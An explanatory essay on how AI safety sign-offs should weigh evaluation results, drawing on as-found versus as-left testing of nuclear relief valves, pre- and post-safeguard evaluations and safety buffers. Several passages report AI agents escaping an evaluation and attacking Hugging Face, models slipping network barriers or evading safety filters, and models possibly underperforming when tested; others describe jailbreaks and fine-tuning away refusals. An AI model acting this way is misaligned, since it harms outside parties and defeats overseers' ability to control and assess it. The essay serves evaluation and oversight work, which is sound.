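# Which evaluation results should decide the safety sign-off of an AI system

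## What a safety sign-off is and which versions of an AI system can be tested

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision, made by someone accountable for it, that an AI system may start or continue to be used for a stated purpose. A company makes one when it releases a chatbot to the public, and so does a hospital when it connects that chatbot to patient records. The person signing wants a test result to rely on and usually has several, because developers test a model before and after training it to refuse harmful requests, with and without filters around it, and both in the laboratory and with users.

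Some of a model's evaluation results, read alone, can be a reason to withhold it, while others are a reason to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also says that the finished model resists attempts to misuse it better than its predecessor did and more often stays within the limits set for it. OpenAI released the model with extra protections.

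### Five decisions that need a sign-off

People tend to picture one decision, the public release. There are at least five.

- Continuing a training run. A model in training has no customers, but it may have tools, and someone may steal it. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A month later a model in training slipped past a network barrier and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
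- Internal use. Employees give the model real work, often with access to the company's code and messages. OpenAI put a "blocking" alignment evaluation in front of this step for Astra, meaning that the evaluation can hold the model back, and then restricted the model's internal use for an initial period.
- Public release.
- Release of a modified version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate system card for an October update of two models that were already in service.
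- Continued service. The model may stay exactly as it was while the world around it changes. New prompting methods and tools appear after a launch and can bring out abilities that nobody could reach before, which is why some developers give their results an expiry date, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large AI developers.

Sign-off arrangements vary. The Frontier Model Forum describes designated decision-makers, often separate from the people who run the tests, who can stop a release or a training run and are formally responsible for the remaining risk. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders supply evidence but do not sign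 off on the system. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute considered the science too young for independent tests to serve as certification.

A test result can arrive in time for one of these decisions but too late for another. A test just before release is early enough to address misuse by outsiders, provided that nobody steals the model first. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if the model itself might act against its developer, training and internal use are already dangerous. OpenAI's rules partly reflect this. The 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described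 a safety review between research and internal deployment, and another between internal and external deployment.

### One model, from first checkpoint to a customer's copy

Suppose a developer builds a language model called Heron. Heron begins as weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the program turns input into output. Training adjusts these numbers little by little, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots.

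The first checkpoint worth testing is the base model, which has learned to continue text and does little else reliably. The developer's staff test it, mostly with automated question sets and measures of how well it predicts specialist writing. These tests are cheap and can give early warning of a jump in ability. They can also mislead, because the model may fail questions that it would answer easily after further training.

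The developer next trains Heron to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. It also keeps a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, so that testers can find out what Heron could do if its protections failed. This version has much the same knowledge but refuses far less often. In-house teams test both versions, and outside testers sometimes get access at this stage too. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that before the release of GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external testers had access for several months to snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. According to the AI Security Institute, good testing requires access to the helpful-only version and the ability to switch safeguards off and on.

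Before release, the developer's employees start using Heron as a coding assistant. The weights alone cannot do that job, so engineers add a configuration: a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), tools, permissions, memory, filters and a harness (the software that runs the model as an agent and manages its tools and repeated attempts). The model is the weights, and the system is the weights and configuration together. Some parts of the configuration are safeguards, which include anything that reduces harm from the model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access.

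A failure can look different in a model than in a system built on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented facts. A bare model may make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may process the wrong refund. High scores on a public leaderboard do not rule out the chatbot's or the agent's failure.

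Internal use also produces logs of real work, which are a new kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of employees' use caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

Eventually the developer chooses one checkpoint and one configuration as the release candidate. This is usually the most heavily tested version of Heron, but also the one with the least time for testing. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological abilities of models, had four business days with Astra before its release, although under a standard adopted by several evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. One way to gain time is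 to test a slightly earlier snapshot and then use automated checks to confirm that later changes made little difference, but Frontier Model Forum calls these checks "not yet reliable". Anthropic tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement of catastrophic risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

After release, some people use Heron through the developer's app, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. Others send requests through a programming interface (API) that adds no such instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app than through the API, so "the released model" may refer to more than one version to test. Anyone with an account can now test Heron, but they don't have the weights and can't turn off the filters, and the developer monitors the traffic.

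Some months later the developer updates Heron, either by training new weights or by changing only the configuration. A configuration change can be large. For example, at the end of September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix covering "dots" to the Astra card. Dots are always-on agents built on the model OpenAI had released that month.

Finally, an insurer fine-tunes Heron, training the weights further on its own claims letters, and connects the result to its payment system. The developer may never have tested a copy like this one, so the insurer or a firm it hires has to do the testing. Singapore AISI advises such testers to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory in place. The AI Security Institute lists fine-tuning and new tools among the changes after which it makes sense to retest, regardless of what the law requires.

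### Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards

Tests of all these Herons answer different questions, and a good part of the apparent disagreement between results comes from mixing the questions up.

Capability is what a system can do. A fairly direct way to measure a dangerous capability is to have novices attempt a simulated version of a harmful project, some using the model and others using ordinary resources, and compare how far each group gets. Evaluators can also run cheaper tests to see whether the model has a particular skill that experts think amateurs lack, or whether it scores below an older model that proved safe enough. The helpful-only version suits all of these tests because, in the scores, a model's refusal to do a task can look like an inability to do it.

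Propensity is what a system tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of propensity, which it reduces to whether the model did the right thing with a given input. To test Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra received about half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results describe the trained model, and the helpful-only version is a poor guide to them because it was trained differently.

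Other tests measure how well the safeguards hold when someone attacks them. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacking program gets *n* attempts to draw harmful help from the model, adjusting its approach as it goes, and the model passes only if it gives none in all *n*. The result depends heavily on *n*. A model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 independent ones in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and an attacker who learns from each answer may succeed more often. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product, so they measure only one layer of the defence, and the whole system could score much better.

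These categories overlap somewhat. Refusal training, for example, is both a safeguard and a change in what the model tends to do. But the distinction is clear enough to classify the Astra results. OpenAI's finding about security flaws concerns capability, the one about staying within limits concerns propensity, and the one about resisting misuse concerns a safeguard.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

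If Heron tries to break into a test network and fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, a clumsy harness or too few attempts. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If *s(e)* is the score a model gets on a set of tasks under elicitation method *e*, then its capability, for the purpose of a sign-off, is the highest *s(e)* over all the methods available to whoever might cause the harm. Testers try only some of those methods, so their best score may equal that maximum or fall below it. Their results therefore show the least the system can do, and a failure like Heron's doesn't rule out that it could do more under another method.

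An evaluation can greatly underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model is now old, and the case is stronger evidence of how much a thin first evaluation can miss than of how much a thorough one can.

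How much this matters depends on whose methods testers have to match. For misuse, testers need to do better than the likely attackers. They may be able to, because they may have a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune it, and help from the people who built it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluation could work for misuse in principle, as long as nobody steals the weights and so removes the testers' advantage, but they doubt that testers outdo attackers in current evaluations. For a model acting on its own, the relevant methods include any that the model might work out, and no tester can list those. The model may also underperform on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

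Developers respond by leaving a margin between the measured score and the level that would worry them, and by setting a date for reassessment. Both seem sensible, but the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure after weeks of fine-tuning and expert effort is much better evidence of inability than a failure after four days, so a sign-off should record which of the two it rests on. Other kinds of results are also better evidence of a problem than of its absence. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but even a hundred failed attacks leave the next attacker's chances uncertain. Likewise, a test that gives a model a seemingly unwatched opportunity to misbehave can reveal misbehaviour but can't rule it out.

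### Three views of which result should decide

On one view, the sign-off should rest on tests run before safeguards are added and before the system is first used, because these come closest to showing the worst the model could do if its safeguards failed. On a second view, it should rest on tests of the exact version and configuration the developer plans to release, because that is what people will use. On a third, it should rest on evidence from the system in operation, because real users, tools and long stretches of work bring out behaviour that no laboratory test reproduces.

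The views differ on whether a test result still holds after the model is changed. Inspectors of physical equipment face a related problem, and they record an item's condition both as they found it and as they left it after repair. The views also differ on whether a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, and on which version and configuration is relevant to a given harm. A thief who copies Heron's weights does not get the filters, so a test of the filters provides no evidence about what the thief can do. The insurer's wrong payments depend on its own copy of the model and the permissions it gave that copy, so a test of the helpful-only model would provide little evidence about them.

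## What equipment tests show before and after maintenance

A model's weights don't corrode as steel does, but people who inspect safety equipment have long had to deal with conflicting test results. A device may fail a test on Monday, be repaired on Tuesday and pass on Wednesday. Both results can be correct because the repair changed the device.

Inspectors test a safety device twice. They do the as-found test when the device comes out of service, before anyone cleans, adjusts or repairs it. They do the as-left test after maintenance, when the device is ready to go back. The as-found result shows whether the device would have worked in an emergency during the period just ended, or at least near the end of it. The as-left result shows the device's condition as it returns to service.

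In a pressure relief valve, a spring presses a disc against an opening in a pipe or vessel. When the pressure inside exceeds the spring's setting, the disc lifts and lets fluid escape before something bursts. The valve may stay closed for years, and a stuck valve can look much like a working one from the outside.

### One valve, four readings

*Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis* (Gross and Harris, 2006) describes a relief valve from a cooling-water system at the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear facility in South Carolina. The valve was set to open at 90 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). When mechanics tested it on a stand in July 2004, it did not open until 145 psig. They repeated the test three times, and it opened at 92, 93 and 93 psig.

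At this site, a used valve passes if it opens within 10% of its setting, which here is 81 to 99 psig. The tolerance for a new valve is 3%, or 87.3 to 92.7 psig.

| Opening pressure (psig) | Ratio to the setting | What an inspector would conclude from this reading alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 145 | 1.61 | The valve was stuck and would not have protected the system at anything near its setting. |
| 92 | 1.02 | The valve opens as accurately as a new one. |
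| 93 (twice) | 1.03 | The valve is well within the limits for a used one and just outside those for a new one. |

One of the three later readings, 93, is 3.3% high, although Gross and Harris describe all three as within the 3% tolerance. Rounding could account for the small excess.

The 145 psi reading is the one that matters to anyone who worked near the system before the test, because after reaching 90 psi, the pressure would have had to rise another 55 psi before the valve opened.

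The mechanics saw no damage, wear or corrosion on the sliding parts. Under an electron microscope, the disc showed none of the distortion that would have occurred if its metal surface had welded itself to the seat, as one theory proposed. It did carry deposits containing a lot of oxygen. Gross and Harris deduce that oxides had stuck the disc to the seat and that the first opening broke the bond, so the test removed the fault it detected and a second test could not have found it.

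The mechanics had apparently not yet cleaned or repaired the valve when the four readings were taken, so none of them is an as-left result. The valve still needed work because it no longer sealed tightly after its first opening. But the three good readings show how easily a workshop can lose the evidence. If someone had cleaned the disc or pushed it open by hand before the first test, the site's records would probably show a pass.

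### What the Savannah River study counted

The valve was one of about 3,500 at the site, which tested or replaced them every 3.5 years on average. Engineers tested about 105 valves a month and wanted to cut that to 75 by leaving valves in service longer. To justify this, they needed to know how valves perform after years of use, so they collected test results from May 2002 to April 2005.

The main data set contains 319 valves. It excludes new, unused valves and valves damaged during removal or transport. It also excludes two facilities where staff kept a tested spare for each position and swapped it with the installed valve, because this made it hard to know how long a given valve had been in use.

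The analysts also excluded every retest after servicing, reasoning that it would not reflect the valve's condition in service. Averaging the cooling-water valve's four readings gives about 106 psig, or 1.18 times the setting, which suggests a valve somewhat out of adjustment when it was actually stuck. Counting each reading as a separate test would have produced one failure and three passes for the same valve.

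The ratio of a valve's first opening pressure to its set pressure averaged 1.034 (95% confidence interval 1.022 to 1.046), and 90% of the valves had ratios below 1.091. The median was only 1.008, so a typical valve opened almost exactly at its set pressure, and a small number of very bad valves pulled the mean up. The highest ratio, 2.4, came from a gas valve set at 15 pounds, which must have stayed closed until about 36. After repeated testing, its ratio settled at 1.0.

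The next highest ratio was 1.61, for a valve with a setting of 90 pounds. The cooling-water valve had the same ratio and setting, but Gross and Harris describe this one as a steam valve with debris in its inlet and outlet, so either two valves had the same figures or one of the descriptions is wrong. They found no cause for the remaining high ratios, down to 1.12. In each of those cases the ratio settled after repeated testing, so a workshop that recorded only the last reading would have missed the high ratio.

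For a safety device, the worst results matter more than the average. In the original data, which included leaking and damaged valves, about 11% of valves failed to open within 10% of their setting, and 1.9% had a ratio above 1.5, which the site called "stuck shut".

The true share of stuck valves may have been higher, because some valves had already been opened by hand before their first recorded test. Many relief valves have an outside lever that lifts the disc, and a worker may pull it before unbolting the valve to make sure that no pressure is left in the line. Engineers call this stroking the valve. It frees a stuck disc, so the workshop's first reading is closer to what the second would have been. This always biases the reading towards a lower opening pressure, which makes a stuck valve appear to work properly.

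Gross and Harris checked for this by excluding the 184 valves whose first reading was within 1% of their average, since those were the ones someone might have stroked. Their statistical conclusions stayed the same. This is decent evidence that stroking did not distort the trends they were studying, but it can't reveal a failure that a worker cleared with the lever before anyone measured it.

### When work before a test is acceptable

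Pulling the lever is an example of preconditioning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its inspectors, *Maintenance* (1998), defines preconditioning as any alteration, manipulation or adjustment of the physical condition of equipment before a required test. The commission does not ban it outright.

Preconditioning is acceptable if it is done to protect people or equipment, or to follow the manufacturer's recommendations. The protection should outweigh what the plant would learn from testing the equipment as found, and the plant should have evaluated and documented the practice beforehand. Preconditioning is unacceptable if it makes the equipment pass by changing how it performs, because this could hide the equipment's earlier condition.

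One acceptable case concerns emergency diesel generators made by Transamerica Delaval. Water tended to collect in their cylinders while they stood idle, and because water hardly compresses, starting an engine with water inside could wreck it. Operators may therefore blow the water out before a planned start by turning the engine over with small valves on the cylinders open. They may do this only a limited number of times a year and must still make some starts in the as-found condition. The NRC also wants the plant to consider how much water came out and whether it would have stopped the generator from working. These rules protect the engine while preserving most of the information about its as-found condition. The same routine may be unacceptable on a make of diesel that does not collect water.

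In one unacceptable case, a single control-room switch at a plant operated two valves on a heat exchanger. Both had to open in an accident, and staff timed them every quarter. They turned the switch and timed valve A while valve B opened along with it. Then they closed both valves, turned the switch again and timed valve B. Valve B had therefore always been opened once shortly before its test, so the test would have missed a valve that was sluggish on the first movement and free on the second. The inspectors cited the plant for a violation, although nothing in the account suggests that anyone meant to cheat. Timing both valves on the first movement would have avoided the problem.

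Whether preconditioning matters also depends on which test comes next. Compressed air turns the Delaval engine over, entering the cylinders through air-start valves that have their own periodic test. Blowing out the cylinders exercises these valves, so it can spoil the valve test if staff schedule that test straight afterwards, though the same preparation can be acceptable before a different test.

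The NRC gives inspectors five questions to ask about any such practice:

- Does it ensure that the equipment will meet the test's criteria?
- Would the equipment have failed without it?
- Does it bypass or mask the as-found condition?
- Does the plant routinely do preventive maintenance just before the test?
- Does it do the maintenance at that point only because this suits the schedule?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, and the practice also fits the definition of unacceptable preconditioning, the inspector should treat it as unacceptable and consider whether the plant has broken the regulations. The question about failure is hard to answer once a technician has greased a valve stem, because no test can then show how the valve would have moved without the grease. This is a good reason to require the evaluation before the work starts.

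Because a plant loses money every day it is shut down for maintenance, operators are often tempted to do the maintenance first and count a single test as both the check on the repair and the periodic test. The NRC warns that such a test does not demonstrate that the equipment was operable over a surveillance interval, the time between two periodic tests. The test provides a baseline for later comparison, but it can't show that the equipment would have worked a month earlier, and it is only weak evidence that it will still work in two years.

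This guidance is 28 years old and appears to still be in force. The NRC (2026) still listed it under its original date in the contents of its inspection manual on August 28, 2026. The current inspection procedure, NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), took effect on July 1. It repeats the definition of unacceptable preconditioning almost word for word and refers inspectors to the 1998 text for details. Inspectors may watch a periodic test that also serves as the check on a repair, but they may not count it towards both of their inspection quotas. The guidance cites the 1995 guidelines on testing pumps and valves, whose current edition is Hansing's *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025).

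A formal requirement to test equipment before maintenance seems to be more recent in the oil and chemical industries. According to *API 570 now officially mandates "As-Received" Bench Testing*, a post on the safety website SAFTENG, the 2024 edition of an American Petroleum Institute inspection code requires workshops to test a relief valve before they clean it or take it apart. Some workshops used to clean valves first, which hid failures and corrupted the records that plants used to decide how often to test.

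### How as-found results set the next interval

Those decisions depend on as-found results because only they show how time in service changes a valve. The Savannah River engineers plotted the ratio of opening pressure to set pressure against years in service. Across all 319 valves, the ratio rose by 0.06% a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. For air and gas valves, Gross and Harris put the rise at no more than 1% a year. The ratio rose fastest, by about 2.3% a year, in small liquid-service valves with soft seats, which are made of a rubbery material that hardens with age. At that rate, a valve that started exactly at its set pressure would open about 9% above it after four years, close to the 10% allowance.

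The site then lengthened its intervals group by group. Air and gas valves could go up to seven years between tests if they were sheltered from the weather and had opened within 10% of their setting at the last test. Steam valves could go up to three years. The site also gave heavy weight to each valve's last two or three results. It could not have set these intervals using as-left results, because nearly every valve passes after a competent repair and nearly all would have qualified for the longest interval.

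Even good as-found results don't show how long a valve had been stuck before the test. Suppose a fraction *r* of valves sticks each year, at random times, and the plant tests every *T* years. For small *r*, about *rT* of the valves will be stuck when the test comes. They will have been stuck for half the interval on average, so about *rT*/2 of the valves in service are stuck at a typical moment. If a plant finds 2% stuck at 3.5 years, about 1% were stuck at a typical moment. If it doubles the interval to seven years, it should expect to find 4% stuck, with 2% stuck at a typical moment.

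However, valves may not stick at random times. A valve that fails its test after three years may have failed in the first, leaving the plant without protection for most of the interval. Gross and Harris raise this concern and answer that average ratios did not differ between manufacturers. That seems a weak answer, since an average can't show when a particular valve failed. Time in service also explained little of the variation between valves, at most 21% in any group they report. A flat average trend is a reason to lengthen test intervals for a whole group, but it gives much less assurance about one valve in a dirty pipe.

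Regulators also tie how often equipment is tested to its past results. NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50*, a US federal regulation, requires a reactor's containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, to pass periodic leak tests. Under the stricter of its two options, a plant that fails the overall leak test twice in a row must repeat it at every refuelling shutdown or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until it passes twice in a row. Under the other option, the containment's past performance determines the interval. A draft guideline for that option from NEI, the US nuclear industry's association, would let plants with a good enough record wait up to 15 years between tests.

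### Which decision needs which result

A plant manager deciding whether a valve can go back into service needs the as-left result. A good as-found result is not enough if mechanics have worked on the valve since, because maintenance can introduce faults. For the same reason, Appendix J requires a new leak test after any major modification to the containment. The NRC also tells inspectors to look for maintenance mistakes that an as-left test may miss, such as badly tightened bolts or poor electrical connections, which can cause trouble months later.

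The manager needs the as-found result to decide whether to test sooner next time, whether to check similar valves elsewhere, and whether the plant has been running without protection. A successful repair doesn't answer these questions. When an inspector's gauge fails its calibration check, the NRC also wants the plant to trace every test that relied on it and work out whether those results still hold, because fixing the gauge doesn't correct earlier readings.

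A device can also pass on one count and fail on the other. One steam valve at Savannah River, set to open at 165 psig, was tested in the workshop every two years and passed the first two times. On the third test it opened at 154 psig, which was about 7% low but within the limits for a used valve, so it would have relieved the pressure in an emergency. However, its seat leaked, and it needed a repair before it could return to service. The cooling-water valve had a more dangerous fault, but its second opening-pressure reading no longer showed it.

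Under the containment rules, a plant can keep the results from both before and after repairs. Once the inspection before an overall leak test has begun, Appendix J forbids repairs and adjustments until the test, so that the containment is tested as close to "as is" as practical. Valves must close in the normal way, with no practice run or extra tightening by hand. If leaks spoil the test, staff stop, measure the leakage through each path, make repairs and test again. Their report must include the repairs and the change in the leakage rate. The one exception is that if the inspection finds structural deterioration, staff repair it before they pressurise the building and report both the deterioration and the repair.

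## The case for deciding on tests made before safeguards and before first use

Some AI safety researchers want a sign-off to rest on what a model can do without safeguards, because a test with safeguards in place can hide that capability. Inspectors test a relief valve before cleaning it for much the same reason, since cleaning can hide a fault.

Their argument goes like this:

1. Safeguards can fail, users can sometimes remove them, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the filters and monitoring behind.
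2. A model can do harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally.
3. A precaution helps only if it is in place before the harm.
4. The developer should therefore find out early what the model can do without safeguards, and choose its precautions to match.

"Before safeguards" describes the version tested and "before first use" describes when it is tested, so a test can meet one condition without the other. A developer that tests a helpful-only model a week before launch is testing without safeguards, but possibly not before first use, because its employees may already have used the model for months. The unprotected version may also not come first. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, point out that developers often train a model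 to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, no unprotected version exists until someone builds one for testing.

### How safeguards fail

The evidence for the first premise is good. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of tests by the AI Security Institute, or AISI. Every system tested had a weakness that let people get past its protections. The protections had improved, though. The time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That would put off a casual user, but probably not a determined group. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended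 systems.

Some safeguards are also easy to remove. Bowen and colleagues note that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they chose, so a customer could train the refusals away. When the researchers fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 family to stop refusing, the models refused much less often and answered chemistry questions as accurately as before. This suggests that the refusal training had not removed the underlying knowledge.

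Theft is harder to study, since nobody has a useful count of stolen models. It is worrying because a developer can't undo it. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but someone could steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

### Harm before release

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even before its release. Outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Manufacturers can wait until just before sale to crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to the buyer.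 METR compares powerful models instead to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to contain from the start of the research.

METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and not to build a model that their safeguards can't handle. It also asks for tighter security, internal monitoring, public disclosure of how companies make these decisions, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It supports early testing as a basis for precautions, but would also keep the test before release, which it calls "likely a necessary measure".

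In January 2025 this was mostly an argument about what might happen. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its cybersecurity evaluations, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts. The evaluation tested them on very difficult hacking problems. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic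 that probes its models for dangers, told his staff to remember this as "the first true AI safety incident".

The incident is strong evidence for the second premise. The agents harmed an outside company during a test, with no customer or thief involved, and no release decision could have prevented the harm. The incident is not evidence about theft or about misuse by employees.

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the open internet. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately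 given the agents internet access and turned off the filters meant to stop cyberattacks. He has a point, and those 19 actions are weak evidence about ordinary customers' use. But testers create these conditions on purpose to measure capability, so the harm is a real consequence of measuring it.

The view that early tests without safeguards should decide the sign-off faces a difficulty, because running such a test is already a risky use of the model, and the result comes too late to set the precautions for the test itself. Those precautions have to be based on an earlier result and a guess about how much the model has improved since.

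OpenAI did something like this with Astra. About a month before the release, after deciding that the model might reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The company acted without waiting for certainty, as METR had recommended.

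### The safety buffer

A safety buffer makes the guess explicit. The developer decides what score on a capability test would be dangerous, sets an alarm at a lower score, and tests the model at intervals during training. Training continues under the existing precautions until the score reaches the alarm. The developer then stops training until stronger precautions are in place.

The buffer is *D* − *A*, where *D* is the dangerous level and *A* is the alarm level. A score is only a lower bound, so a model that scores just under *A* may have a true level some amount *e* above its score. If the model then gains a further amount *g* before the next test, it stays below the dangerous level only if *e* + *g* is smaller than *D* − *A*. If training continues while staff analyse the results, *g* includes any gains made in that time.

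Suppose the developer of Heron has a 100-point test of hacking skill, and its experts consider a score of 60 dangerous. It sets the alarm at 40 and tests every two months. It believes that the test understates Heron's skill by about 4 points and that Heron gains at most 10 points between tests. A model that scores 39 would have a true level of at most about 53 by the next test, so a 20-point buffer seems comfortable. The table shows what happens if the developer is right about Heron's rate of improvement, and if it adopts a better training method after the March test.

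| Test | Expected pace: score (true level) | Better training method: score (true level) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 28 (32) | 28 (32) |
| March | 37 (41) | 37 (41) |
| May | 46 (50) | 59 (63) |

At the expected pace, the alarm goes off in May with 10 points to spare. With the better method, Heron gains 22 points in two months and passes 60 about eight days before the May test, possibly while employees are using it. The May score of 59 also makes it look, misleadingly, as though the developer stopped just in time.

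Monthly testing would have fixed this problem. If the 22 points came steadily, an April test would have scored 48 and set off the alarm while the true level was 52. More frequent tests help less if the gain comes all at once, as it can when someone gives the model a better harness. The developer could instead lower the alarm to 30, which Heron would have reached in March, but would then pay for strict precautions around models that may be far from dangerous.

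Recent models have made large jumps. The testing company Irregular gives models offensive-security tasks on real, current software, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. These results show that specialists can badly misjudge *g*, but they don't prove that any developer's buffer failed, because they compare finished models and a developer can test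 many checkpoints in between.

Part of the problem may be the choice of score. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8 to the power of 20). If its success rate at each step rises to 98%, it completes about 67%. A buffer expressed in pass rates would give hardly any warning of that increase. On an older 32-step simulation, AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes, which seems a better basis for an alarm because it rises before the first full success.

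A large enough buffer also makes it safer to rely on tests of a slightly earlier snapshot, but how much safer depends on the training that follows. The last tenth of a model's basic training on text may add little to its capabilities, while the later training that turns it into an agent could add a lot.

### What FAR.AI found in companies' safety reports

Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' published safety reports for 2024-generation models, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that companies rarely evaluated both the unprotected and the protected version of a model, that they had no common standard for methods and terms, and that many results were too vague for a regulator to use.

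OpenAI's reporting was the best, with detailed results for o1 both before and after safeguards. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how low, and gave no results for the protected version. Google reported only on the protected version. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Its published finding on chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence saying that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious people could do. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested the protected versions, perhaps because they could not get access to the unprotected ones.

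The paper's central claim is that either result alone can mislead, because the right decision depends on the combination:

| | The protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unprotected model shows no dangerous capability** | Likely safe to release, even with open weights | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
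| **Unprotected model shows dangerous capability** | Possibly safe as a restricted online service, with the weights well secured | Not safe to release in any form |

Bowen and colleagues scored four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone do harm but are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. The researchers also wrote 39 requests that were more openly dangerous and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two models would have seemed about equally dangerous.

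These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers had no access to the unprotected models and used the mild questions as a substitute, and knowing chemistry is far from being able to make a weapon. With only 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's compliance rate is about 16 percentage points either way. The conclusion also depends on the accuracy threshold. If 60% is too high, OpenAI should not have released GPT-4o without stronger safeguards. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the researchers' own summary of the paper (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), calls the thresholds arbitrary. The models are now obsolete, but the case study is useful as an illustration of the method.

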